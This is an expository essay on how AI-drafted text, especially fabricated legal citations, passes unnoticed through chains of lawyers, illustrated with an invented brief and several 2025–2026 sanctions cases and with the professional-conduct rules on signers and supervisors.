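# Provenance of AI-Drafted Work in Chains of Professional Delegation

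## Delegated professional work and the meaning of provenance

Court briefs, audit reports, consulting studies and many other professional documents pass through several people before anyone signs them. A junior drafts, somebody more senior rewrites, a colleague at another firm adds a part, and the person who signs may have written none of it. The people who handle a piece of work, from first draft to final use, form a delegation chain. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the chain may also include an AI system, and people further along often don't know it.

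Provenance is information about where a text came from, what happened to it afterward and what anyone checked. Art dealers use the same word for the record of who has owned a painting. Most of the public evidence about professional documents comes from law, because courts publish decisions about faulty filings, while an audit firm or consultancy that catches a bad draft can keep it private.

### An invented brief and the people who handle it

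Suppose a packaging company sues a supplier in federal court in Kansas, and the supplier asks the judge to dismiss the case. The company's lawyers, at a firm in Chicago, have to file a brief opposing dismissal.

A law student working at the firm for the summer is asked to outline the argument. The student puts the question to a chatbot, which returns four headings and eight cases with a sentence on each. The student looks up three of the cases, finds all three, tidies the wording and pastes the result into a Word file. If two of the eight cases do not exist, looking up three at random would miss both 36% of the time. At this stage, only the student knows what the chatbot received, what it returned, and which cases have been looked up.

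The student sends the associate the outline as a Word file with a two-line email, and the AI chat stays in the student's account. Because the citations are in proper form, the associate assumes they came from a legal research database and expands the outline into twelve pages of argument. The draft then goes to co-counsel, a second firm on the case that knows the packaging trade better. Co-counsel see a document from "the Chicago firm" and cannot tell the student's sentences from the associate's. They write a section on damages and leave the other sections alone because those are someone else's work. If they used AI for their own section, the Chicago firm does not hear about it.

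Two evenings before the deadline, the supervising partner in Chicago reads a clean copy. The partner can judge the argument and knows how careful the associate usually is, but nothing in the copy shows that the student or the chatbot worked on it.

Local counsel comes last. The Chicago firm needs this Kansas lawyer because its own lawyers do not belong to that court's bar. The court's rules require a member of its bar to sign such papers too, and to "participate meaningfully" in the case to the extent the court requires, as Richmond notes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (2025). Some local counsel help run the case, and others serve as what lawyers call a "mail drop" or a "rubber stamp". In a North Carolina case that Richmond recounts, which did not involve AI, local counsel was on vacation and saw a motion bearing his signature only after lead counsel had filed it.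 Local counsel in the invented case does see the document before filing, in a PDF that arrives at noon to be filed at five. The judge receives the same PDF, with the lawyers' names at the end.

Nobody in this chain has lied or hidden anything. Each person handed over the document, as people in that position normally do.

### Three kinds of provenance

An origin label is a statement or mark indicating that AI produced all or part of a text. The student could have typed one at the top of the outline in a few seconds. The associate would then have known that AI was used, but not which of the eight cases were real.

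A process record shows how a text was made. For the brief, it would consist of the student's chat, the associate's successive versions and co-counsel's tracked changes. From these, a patient reader could work out that all eight cases came from a single chatbot reply and that no one had searched a case-law database beforehand.

A verification record lists who checked which statement against which source, and the result. For example, it might show that the associate opened the fourth case, read the cited page and found that it supports the sentence, and that a search for the sixth case found nothing. The record need not mention AI. A firm could have a complete log of prompts and outputs for a brief that nobody checked, or could have checked a brief fully without being able to trace where its first draft came from.

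Provenance, meaning where a text came from, is different from authorship, meaning whose work it counts as, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, in what US lawyers call ghostwriting, a lawyer anonymously prepares court papers for someone who appears without a lawyer, and that person presents them to the court as their own work, under their own name.

Accuracy is also separate from provenance. If the associate had added a ninth case from memory and misstated its holding, the label "written by a human" would have been correct even though the sentence was wrong, while several of the chatbot's cases were real and relevant. A verification record comes closest to showing accuracy, but a person can check carelessly and still document the check properly.

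Accountability means having to answer for the document. Local counsel is accountable to the court for the brief but knows almost nothing about its history, while the student who knows the most about it did not sign anything.

### What the rules require of signers and supervisors

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs papers in civil cases before US district courts, the trial courts of the federal system. At least one attorney of record must sign each paper (or the party, if the party has no lawyer). By presenting it, the lawyer certifies four things to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

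- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law;
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or will probably have it after further investigation, in which case the paper must say so;
- its denials of the other side's facts fit the evidence, or rest on a reasonable belief or lack of information.

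A lawyer makes this certification by signing the paper, filing it, submitting it or later arguing from it, so a lawyer who learns that a point has no merit may not go on pressing it. The signer cannot pass the duty to a colleague. The US Supreme Court held in 1989, in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, that a lawyer who signs is telling the court that he "personally has applied his own judgment". If the other side asks for sanctions, the court compares the signer's conduct with what a reasonable lawyer would have done with the knowledge available at the time. It may then impose a penalty, but does not have to.

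These provisions concern the inquiry behind a paper and do not address who or what drafted it. An invented case fails the requirement about legal arguments whatever its source. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known decision on the subject, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeals courts have since repeated that line, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The signature is also poor evidence of provenance, because it looks the same whether the lawyer read all eight cases or none.

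Duties inside a law firm come from a different set of rules, the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, published by the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. They bind lawyers once a state adopts its own version. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers* stays close to the model. Partners and other managers must make "reasonable efforts" to see that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to see that the other lawyer follows them. A supervisor who orders the other lawyer's violation, or approves it knowing the specific conduct, is responsible for it. Under the ABA's *Rule 5.1*, a partner or direct supervisor is also responsible if they learn of the conduct while the damage can still be avoided or limited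 and fail to take reasonable action.

Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer* holds lawyers to the rules of professional conduct even when they act on someone else's instructions. The one exception is that a subordinate may follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. This exception would hardly cover citing a source that doesn't exist, since the duty to cite real sources is not open to reasonable dispute.

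Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* extends the scheme of Rule 5.1 to nonlawyers, such as paralegals and investigators, and the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* ends with the same duty to act on a problem discovered in time. In the invented brief, the student falls under Rule 5.3 and the associate under Rule 5.1, and the partner is responsible for reasonably supervising both. The rules fit the second firm less well, because the managers' duty covers lawyers in their own firm and the supervisor's duty depends on direct authority, which co-counsel may not have over each other. The brief can therefore pass between the two firms without anyone having a clear duty under these rules to oversee the people who wrote it.

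Rule 5.3 refers to a "person", which a chatbot is not. States have begun to address AI more directly. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would leave the duties with human supervisors and specify what they involve. Managers would have to make reasonable efforts to set internal AI policies, and lawyers would have to instruct their nonlawyer assistants about the use of AI. Colorado has adopted a more general statement that a lawyer who uses technology "directly or indirectly" may be accountable for a resulting violation, according to the text printed in Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). "Indirectly" seems broad enough to cover a partner whose only contact with a chatbot was through a student's outline.

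### Why language models invent citations

A fabricated citation is a reference to a source that does not exist, or a quotation that the cited source does not contain. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can produce one because of how it generates text. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, and the software adds one of the likely ones. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities match the patterns in a huge body of text.

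A legal citation is an easy pattern for a language model to match: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. The training text contains many examples of that form, but the fact that a particular page of a particular volume holds a particular case may appear there only once or twice, or never. For a famous case, the true citation is by far the most likely continuation. On an obscure point, many names and numbers may be about equally likely, and the model can produce a well-formed citation to a case that does not exist. It produces true and false citations by the same steps, none of which involves checking a list of real cases.

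Later training can make a model more or less likely to guess. If the scoring gives credit for right answers and nothing for "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes abstains. Connecting the model to a database helps more directly, because the software can then search for real cases and give the model their text, though the model can still misread them. Free Law Project, the US non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers such a connection to CourtListener, its free archive of court decisions.

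Asking a chatbot to confirm that a case exists is no safeguard if the chatbot has no way to look it up. When the court and opposing counsel challenged the citations in *Mata*, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more bogus citations, according to the summary in Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*.

Fluent prose makes careless research harder to notice. Careless research often used to come with careless writing, such as a missing page number, a citation in the wrong form, or a paragraph that trailed off. A busy partner could use these slips to decide where to check more closely. Text from a current model is equally polished throughout, including where the model had little basis for what it wrote.

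Some errors involve no invented source. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client had no need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A search of CourtListener will expose a case that does not exist. Checking whether a real case supports the sentence citing it requires a careful read of the case, and checking whether another court has overturned it requires a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute is likely to spot a needless concession. Local counsel who receives a PDF at noon and must file it by five has time to search for eight cases but probably doesn't know enough to catch the concession.

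### How common AI use and AI fabrications are

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to recurring survey results in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use was higher in professional services (24%) and finance (29%). Only 26% of employees said that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI. The survey covers every kind of use, so it does not measure how many documents contain AI-drafted text. Use is close to universal among people in the student's position in the invented chain. Hicks reports a 2026 survey by the legal news service Law360 Pulse in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, so a partner would usually be wrong to assume that a summer associate's outline involved no AI.

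The standard count of court cases involving material invented by AI is a database that Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* on 23 November 2026. A case normally qualifies only if a court or tribunal found or implied in a decision that a party relied on such material, usually fake citations but sometimes other AI-generated content. Allegations alone do not normally qualify, though Charlotin uses judgement to make some exceptions. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, by Hicks's account, and only some of those filings will have passed through a chain of delegation.

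Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". That may well be right for citations to nonexistent cases, which are the easiest error for an opponent or a judge to prove. The database is a much weaker guide to mistakes that pass for ordinary legal writing. It also omits errors that someone in the chain catches before filing. If the associate had searched for the sixth case and deleted it, no court would have written about it.

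## What lawyers in the chain knew about AI use in sanctioned filings

A judge who suspects a fabricated citation will usually order the lawyers to explain, often under oath, who drafted the filing, who read it and where the citation came from. Their answers describe delegation chains in more detail than law firms normally make public. In six matters from 2025 and 2026, five American and one English, the published record is detailed enough to trace AI-generated text from one person to the next. In two, the text passed between firms. In the others, it went up from a junior lawyer, down from a partner, or from one brief into another.

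### Between firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a policyholder sued her insurer in federal court in California. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented her together. In April 2025 they had to file a ten-page brief about internal documents that the insurer wanted to keep confidential. The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master for that dispute.

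A partner at Ellis George was busy preparing for a trial, so he wrote an outline with the help of two AI legal research tools and Google's Gemini, and emailed it to K&L Gates. An associate there turned it into a brief, did further research on Westlaw, a legal database, and checked the cases found there, but did not check the cases in the outline. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and believed that the partner's citations were "already cite checked". A K&L Gates partner read the draft on a Saturday, made general comments, and presumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Ellis George had agreed to handle the final steps, but its partner assumed that the people drafting the brief had checked the citations.

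Nobody at K&L Gates knew or asked about the AI tools. The firm blocks its own lawyers from using such tools until they have had training, but the block didn't apply to text from another firm. The Ellis George partner who signed the brief was the only person who knew about the tools. He had also read the state bar's guidance on AI, but he filed the brief without checking the citations or asking anyone else to.

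About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist and several quotations were invented, though some errors were only wrong page numbers. A random check of five citations would have had an 89% chance of including at least one of the nine.

Wilner found the errors because the authorities seemed persuasive and he wanted to read them. He emailed the lawyers about two that he could not verify. About two hours later they filed a corrected brief, and the K&L Gates associate emailed to explain that the two references had been "inadvertently included". The corrected brief fixed those two but still contained about half a dozen other errors. The K&L Gates partner later explained that he had thought the problem was probably limited to the two citations and had come from trouble uploading the file. If he had known that the outline came partly from AI tools,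 the two bad citations might have made him suspect the rest of it. The Ellis George partner knew about the AI use, and he supplied the two replacement citations.

The AI use came out only when Wilner demanded sworn explanations. He struck the brief, refused the disclosure the client sought, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, most of it for his own fees. He blamed the Ellis George partner for putting the other lawyers "in harm's way" by sending them the outline without saying where it came from, and K&L Gates for failing to check it. He did not penalize any individual lawyer.

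The public record of *N.Z. v. Fenix International*, a proposed class action against the company behind OnlyFans, is thinner, but the same thing seems to have happened. The firm Hagens Berman filed four briefs containing AI errors. ABA Journal's *Plaintiffs firm fined for filing 'hallucinated' material in OnlyFans case* reports that an outside lawyer on the case had used ChatGPT to draft and edit parts of them without verifying the results. Hagens Berman normally proofed and checked sections that other firms contributed, but it skipped the check this time because of "the close relationship, long history" and the outside lawyer's role on the project. *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a later decision by a federal judge in Pennsylvania, quotes that phrase from the sanctions order.

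That check would have worked whether or not the firm knew about ChatGPT. The firm may have been reasonable to trust a longstanding colleague when she did her own research, but that trust gave it no way to notice that her method had changed.

Law360's *OnlyFans Users May Face Sanctions Over AI 'Misuse'* reports that, before the sanctions hearing, counsel admitted that ChatGPT had been used and asked to correct the briefs. The judge fined the outside lawyer $3,000. Hagens Berman and one of its partners owed the other $10,000, which makes up the $13,000 total given in Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025). According to Law360's *N.Z. et al v. Fenix International Limited et al* (2025), the judge also dismissed the suit with permission to refile, and had earlier complained that the firm's lawyers were not contrite enough. The partner said publicly that nobody at the firm had used AI and that the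 outside lawyer had not followed the firm's AI protocols.

### Upward from a law clerk

In *Lifetime Well*, a New York firm was defending an online retailer against a trademark suit in Pennsylvania. The firm assigned the research for a motion to dismiss to its new law clerk, a 2025 law graduate. The clerk used Lexis+ AI and Protégé, two research products from LexisNexis, and did not tell the firm. The senior lawyer asked the clerk to "double confirm all of the citations" and accepted the clerk's assurance that this was done. Local counsel in Pennsylvania then signed the motion without reading the cases. Kearney counted at least eight false citations in it. Some of the cases were real but did not support the point, and some of the quotations were not in the opinions cited.

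The senior lawyer's question was sensible, and would have been equally so if the clerk had worked from a printed textbook, but the only answer she got was yes. If the clerk had listed the pages read for each case, she could have checked two or three of them. After the court intervened, the clerk produced a spreadsheet explaining each citation. The firm ran it through at least two AI detectors, which rated the explanations as entirely AI-generated. Regardless of how reliable those ratings were, Kearney complained that the senior lawyer had still not described reading the cases.

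The firm had missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. On 18 November 2025, the other side pointed out that a quotation in the motion did not exist. The same day, staff at the firm caught the clerk using AI without disclosure in two other matters, but nobody connected the two discoveries. The senior lawyer filed another brief a week later, and the judge's order listing the false citations arrived the next day.

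She dismissed the clerk and announced that she would immediately dismiss anyone else who used AI. That policy also gives the next clerk a reason to hide AI use. Kearney thought the dismissal misplaced the blame. He ordered her to pay $4,000 from her own funds to a legal aid project and to send the decision to the judges in the clerk's two other cases. She had argued that three business days were too few to prepare the motion, and he replied that the dispute went back to July.

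Kearney did not fine local counsel, who had accepted responsibility, taken a course and changed the way he works with the New York firm. The firm must now send him every filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with a table of authorities and copies of the decisions, statutes and secondary sources it relies on. He will review them and certify the filing. The arrangement does not require the New York firm to say anything about AI, but it makes a nonexistent case hard to hide, since there is no opinion to attach unless somebody generates a fake one, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. Misread cases are harder to catch, but local counsel will have the opinions and two days to read them.

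### Upward through two supervisors at Pinsent Masons

The English case has the best evidence of a drafter's exchanges with an AI system. Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, gave the court 59 pages of chat logs. Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, compares them with the emails the lawyers were sending each other at the time. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) describes the events as "an unfortunate case of delegation".

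The case was a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement. On 20 March 2026 Judge Mullen asked what power the court had to release a departing liquidator from liability. A junior associate, whom the judge calls Lawyer A, put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. After a false start, the program cited rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules as the source of the power. When Lawyer A asked for the exact wording, the program generated a provision in convincing statutory style, followed by advice to verify it on the government's legislation website. The real rule 12.37(5) covers who may apply for a transfer when an administrator is leaving, not release from liability.

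Lawyer A emailed the invented text to the senior associate on the matter that day, without mentioning the AI program or its warning. The senior associate had once looked for such a power herself and not found it. She thought Lawyer A had found something she had missed, which seemed plausible because courts had granted these releases before.

On 30 March Lawyer A had the program draft a letter to the court. The supervising partner accepted the quotation without opening the rule and replied at 1.10 pm that the documents looked "good to go". An hour later the senior associate, who did not open the rule either, approved the letter after a cursory look because the partner had already checked it.

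Lawyer A seems to have had doubts. At 2.27 pm Lawyer A asked the program for the exact wording again, and it returned the same invented text with stronger advice to verify it before filing. The program also tried to look up the rule but failed. Lawyer A then described the wording as more of a paraphrase and removed the quotation marks, but left it in italics after the words "provides as follows". The letter went to the court at 2.51 pm. On the evidence before Mullen, neither supervisor heard about this second conversation.

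Mullen was surprised by a rule he had never noticed, so he looked it up. On 14 April the court asked the firm where the words came from. The senior associate asked Lawyer A the same question, adding that if the text was a summary, they would have to explain that. Lawyer A replied that it was a summary, which was why it had no quotation marks. By then Lawyer A had pasted the real rule into the program, which had replied that the quoted words appeared nowhere in the rule and recommended a frank admission. In a second letter, the firm instead told the court that the passage was a "summary conclusion" and had not been "intended as a direct quotation", which astonished Mullen. Nobody had shown this letter to the partner.

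The senior associate asked what a supervisor should ask about provenance, but the answer misled her. The chat logs would have corrected it, but only Lawyer A had them until the judge began asking about AI. Reading the rule would have been quicker than reading the logs. The senior associate did read the real provisions before approving the second letter and was confused about why the firm had cited rule 12.37(5) at all, but she was concentrating on getting an urgent explanation to the court and did not pursue it.

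She knew that Lawyer A sometimes used AI, but it had not occurred to her that this was one of those times, and she did not know that AI systems invent text. The firm's policy warned that they do and required staff to check all AI output. Mullen heard no cross-examination and had no statement from Lawyer A, so he made no final findings of fact. He thought the junior associate was more likely to have shown a serious lack of care and judgement than to have been dishonest, according to SCC Online's *Verify Before You File*. The firm referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, and the judge declined to consider contempt proceedings, according to Beaver (2026), *Pinsent Masons Self-Reports To SRA Over Lawyer's Use Of AI*.

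### Downward from a partner

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a supervising partner added the AI text to another lawyer's drafts. Lawyers at the firm Butler Snow were defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of them drafted two procedural motions in May 2025 and sent them to the two partners who supervised him. One partner asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two of the arguments and added the results without verifying them. Five of the citations were false. The drafter corrected grammar and typing errors in the partner's revisions, then signed and filed both motions.

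He knew who had added the citations, and in the first motion they appeared as tracked changes, so he could see which words were new. He treated knowing their source as a reason not to check them. He told the court that he did not typically check citations that either partner added, though he admitted that his signature made him responsible for them.

The second partner, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the other and approved it within about fifteen minutes, partly because his fellow partner had already reviewed it. He said that when partners added authorities, they usually took them from the group's earlier briefs. Judge Anna Manasco was unimpressed because this meant the group reused old citations, apparently without verifying them for the new case. A human drafter's error could have spread the same way.

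Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers in June 2023 that language models could produce convincing and wholly inaccurate research. Anyone who wanted to use one for research needed written permission from a practice group leader and had to check the results by traditional means. The first partner knew the policy and ignored it. The practice group leader had never received a request, which he could have taken as a sign that nobody was using these tools.

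The prisoner's lawyers spotted the false citations and suggested that AI might have caused them. Manasco wrote that the fines in earlier cases were plainly not deterring anyone. She publicly reprimanded the drafter and both partners, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She released the firm because its precautions had been reasonable. She also released two other lawyers whose names appeared under the motions. One had been copied on emails but had done no work on either motion, and the drafter had added the other's name by mistake.

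### From one brief into another

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered two briefs that Lexos's lawyers filed in a patent case on 7 July 2025. One opposed a motion to exclude Lexos's technical expert, and the other opposed summary judgment, a ruling that would end the case without a trial. An outside lawyer with 30 years' experience had the main responsibility for both and worked alongside a Texas firm. He used ChatGPT twice while drafting the brief about the expert. The second time, he told it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour, with supporting case law.

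The first brief had eleven numbered defects, including a nonexistent case, invented quotations and real cases that did not support the points they were cited for. Two of its paragraphs, containing three of the false quotations, were reused in the summary judgment brief, which needed some of the same argument. An associate at the Texas firm, which banned AI use, had written several other sections of that brief without AI. A label saying so would have been accurate for the associate's sections but misleading about the whole brief.

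Five lawyers signed both briefs. Only the outside lawyer knew about ChatGPT.

| Signer | Work on the two briefs | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Outside co-counsel | Drafted most of the text and checked none of ChatGPT's citations | $5,000 |
| Lead lawyer, who ran the Texas firm | Read neither brief | $3,000 |
| Senior lawyer at the Texas firm | Read neither brief and was abroad on the filing date | $3,000 |
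| Associate at the Texas firm | Drafted parts of the second brief; fixed exhibit numbers and typing errors in the first | None |
| Local counsel | Read both in full on the day they were due, but checked no citations | $1,000 |

Judge Julie Robinson found that all five had broken Rule 11 and publicly admonished them. She also revoked the outside lawyer's permission to appear in the case. She was more lenient with the associate, whose superiors had neither asked nor expected him to question the senior lawyer's research. She credited local counsel for admitting his fault and for giving up the sponsorship of out-of-state lawyers for a year.

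Local counsel's account fits the worry that fluent text hides careless research. In an earlier filing, he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the original case and corrected the citation. He said that none of the quotations or citations in these briefs drew his attention. The fabricated ones were complete and properly formatted, so a reviewer who checked only what looked wrong would have missed them all.

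The outside lawyer wrote that humans had generated about 95% of the brief. Robinson compared the original with the corrected version and did not believe him. She added that the human text was mostly generic or cited no authority, while ChatGPT had supplied every citation except the standard references on expert evidence. Even if humans had written 95% of the words, knowing that would hardly have helped a supervisor decide which parts to check.

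In its reply, the opponent exposed the errors, and eight days later Lexos's lawyers asked to file a corrected brief. Nothing in the court's case index pointed to the problem, so the judge learned of it only when she read the papers several months later.

### What the cases share

In all six matters, the person who used AI had not told colleagues by the time of the first filing, and there is no sign that any of those colleagues had asked about AI by then.

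The other lawyers generally had some reason to think the citations were sound, such as a colleague they trusted, a partner's approval, a clerk's promise or another firm's good name. Some of these would usually be good reasons. But in *Lacey* the drafters thought the outline's author had checked the cases, while he thought they would check them. At Pinsent Masons the senior associate relied on the partner's review, but the partner had approved Lawyer A's draft without checking the rule. Adding another reader to such a chain can make everyone more confident even if no one checks the sources.

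In the five matters where the record shows who found the errors, someone outside the chain found them. The judge, the judge's staff or the special master did so in *Lacey*, *Lifetime Well* and the Pinsent Masons matter, and opposing counsel did so in *Johnson* and *Lexos*. They found the errors by looking up what the lawyers had cited, which they could do without knowing beforehand that AI was involved.

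The people who did know about the AI use did not act on it well. The partner in *Lacey* had read his state bar's guidance, the partner in *Johnson* knew his firm's policy, and Lawyer A had repeated warnings on the screen. Telling a colleague might still help, because a second person might take the information more seriously than someone who is tired, rushed and already fond of the answer. The partner in *Lacey* believed that telling his team would have helped. These cases can't show whether it does, because none of them includes a colleague who knew about the AI use before the first filing.

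There may well be many such colleagues. A chain gets into the sanctions record only if the AI text contains an error, everyone in the chain misses it, someone outside catches it and a judge decides to write about it. AI use that causes no visible error leaves no court record, and neither does a draft whose supervisor learns about the chatbot and then checks every cited case. Suppose that only one drafter in twenty tells colleagues about AI use, and that telling them makes no difference to the error rate. There would still be a 74% chance that none of six sanctions cases involved disclosure. The lack of disclosure in these six cases is therefore weak evidence that nondisclosure causes errors.

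The same problem applies to firm policies. K&L Gates, Hagens Berman, Pinsent Masons, Butler Snow and the Texas firm in *Lexos* all had rules on AI, but the errors still got through. A court would not hear about it when such rules worked. The cases do clearly show that a firm's internal ban on AI does not cover co-counsel.

A collection of sanctions can omit even known errors. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a 2025 case in Oregon, the court demanded an explanation for citation errors but did not punish a firm that was forthright. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) uses the case to show that sanctions are not inevitable.

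Butler Snow's response to *Johnson* provides rare information about filings that nobody had complained about. The firm paid 28 lawyers from another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings involving the lawyers named on the two motions. They found no other fabrications, which is good evidence that the five false citations were unusual for this group. The review does not show how many of the 330 filings had AI help that caused no harm.

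The accounts of who knew what may also be unreliable, because most come from lawyers facing punishment, who could benefit from saying they didn't know. Wilner wrote that he had no reason to doubt the sworn statements in *Lacey*, and the other accounts may be just as truthful. But only Pinsent Masons produced a full set of chat logs to compare with what its lawyers remembered, and in *Lifetime Well* the account of what the clerk did comes from the lawyer who dismissed the clerk.

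## Whether responsibility for a document depends on knowing its origin

The lawyers who signed or approved those filings without knowing about the AI could still have looked up the cases. Some judges and commentators infer that it makes little difference whether anyone tells a signer about AI. Grossman, Brown and Grimm (2023), in *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders*, were already questioning the need for special court orders on the subject in August 2023. The argument goes like this:

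1. A signer must confirm every authority in a document, whoever or whatever wrote it.
2. A signer who does so catches whatever a warning about AI would have caught.
3. So nobody needs to tell the signer about AI.

Courts firmly support the claim about the signer's duty. The claim about what a check catches holds for citations to nonexistent cases, but not for several other kinds of error. Even if it held for every kind, the conclusion would apply only to signers who actually check everything.

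### A duty that the signer cannot delegate

A signer's responsibility for a document is a much older idea than language models. In *Pavelic* (1989), a lawyer had signed papers that alleged a forgery without evidence, and the trial judge penalized both him and his firm. The Supreme Court reversed the penalty on the firm because Rule 11 was meant to impress on the individual signer his "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A 1993 amendment made firms normally share responsibility for their lawyers' violations, but the signer remained responsible too.

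Three years before *Pavelic*, a federal appeals court applied the same idea between firms. It held in *Unioil v. E.F. Hutton* that a signer "cannot simply delegate to forwarding co-counsel his duty of reasonable inquiry". Forwarding co-counsel are lawyers who pass a case on to someone else. Knowing exactly where the text came from did not protect the two lawyers in *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), who had filed near copies of another lawyer's complaint and relied on his research. A different appeals court upheld the sanctions against them.

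The duty is somewhat flexible. The committee that drafted the 1983 version of Rule 11 listed circumstances that affect how much inquiry is reasonable, including the time available and whether the signer "depended on forwarding counsel or another member of the bar". Courts allow little of that flexibility for legal citations, because anyone with a database can look them up in minutes.

Magistrate Judge Peter Kang quoted *Unioil* and *Garr* in *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2025), an employment case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An associate at a small firm had signed a letter brief that cited one nonexistent case and misdescribed a real one. She had used CoCounsel, an AI research tool from Westlaw that was new to the firm, and had asked a paralegal to check the citations. The paralegal missed the fake one, and the associate never looked at it. Kang wrote that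 he did not need to know whether the fake citation came from CoCounsel, another AI tool or a copying mistake, because the associate had failed to check it either way. He admonished her and ordered her to take four hours of classes.

In *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2026), Judge Kang fined a law firm's owner $1,001 and barred the firm from paying it for him. The owner's name was in the signature block of a brief he had neither drafted nor read, and he told the court that this was why he had thought its demand for an explanation was not directed at him. California lawyers must report most court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the state bar, which may explain the amount. Rule 11 does not cover disputes over the exchange of evidence, so Kang relied on the court's inherent authority and on its local rules, which incorporate California's rules of professional conduct. He wrote that a supervising lawyer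 should, at minimum, read and understand every pleading and check its citations. The owner had described a good deal of new training, but Kang was concerned that he had not described any procedure for checking citations himself.

Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson went further into the duties of everyone around the drafter in *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma. Eleven filings in a product liability suit contained 14 invented cases and 14 other wrong or misquoted authorities. The lawyer who drafted and signed them admitted that he had used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive. The program had changed his citations, he said, and he had not verified them afterward. Robertson wrote that a lawyer can neither outsource the duty to technology nor delegate it to co-counsel. He set out three factors for future cases:

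- **verification and inquiry:** whether a human checked every cited authority against primary legal sources before filing;
- **candor and correction:** whether counsel promptly disclosed the AI use and corrected the record after the errors came to light;
- **accountability and supervision:** whether supervising and associated lawyers exercised oversight, and whether their firms had safeguards.

The judge added that a firm's lack of an AI policy "does not immunize it; it implicates it". He fined the drafter $3,000. He also fined a second lawyer $2,000; this lawyer had relied on the filings in hearings but had neither drafted nor signed them. A $1,000 fine went to the managing partner of the firm that had referred the case to the drafter. That firm, which had no AI policy for cases it sent to outside lawyers and had apparently reviewed none of the filings, also had to pay half of the other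 side's $23,495.90 in fees and costs. The Oklahoma Bar Association's *It Is About Trust* argues that the state's existing conduct rules already covered every issue in the case.

Other courts have held the same about drafters who blame AI. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal prosecutor had filed an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations. The court held him accountable for his authorities "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". EDRM's *Hallucination or Old-Fashioned Error?* (2026) discusses *Quandel v. Hunt*, a March 2026 Ohio case in which the court thought it did not matter whether AI or a person had caused a false citation.

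Judges who consider a document's origin irrelevant to responsibility still ask about it. The *Quandel* court ordered lawyers to explain under oath what part each had played in the research, drafting and checking, and what they knew about the cause of the errors. In his first order in *Hill*, Judge Kang demanded the "source, origin, and method" of finding the fake case. The associate suggested in her written answer that a software glitch was responsible. Kang found that improbable because the parties, docket number, date and court did not match one another, as often happens when AI invents a citation. The origin helped him judge whether she was being candid, though she had breached her duty either way.

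Knowing the origin might also have led the lawyers in *Lacey* to look beyond the two citations the special master asked about. But a strict enough duty to check makes this knowledge unnecessary too. Following a Louisiana decision, Kang wrote that a lawyer who learns of a false citation must review all the citations, including those nobody has questioned.

### Errors that a citation check misses

The argument works when a cited case does not exist. A signer who tries to open the case will discover this without a warning about AI.

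It also works for the drafter's method in *Mattox*, provided that the check comes last. If he had verified his citations before asking ChatGPT to improve the prose, his verification record would have been accurate only for the earlier draft, not for the brief he filed. A colleague receiving the brief would need to know that it had been edited after the check. It would also be useful to know that the editor was a machine, although a careless human editor could spoil a citation too.

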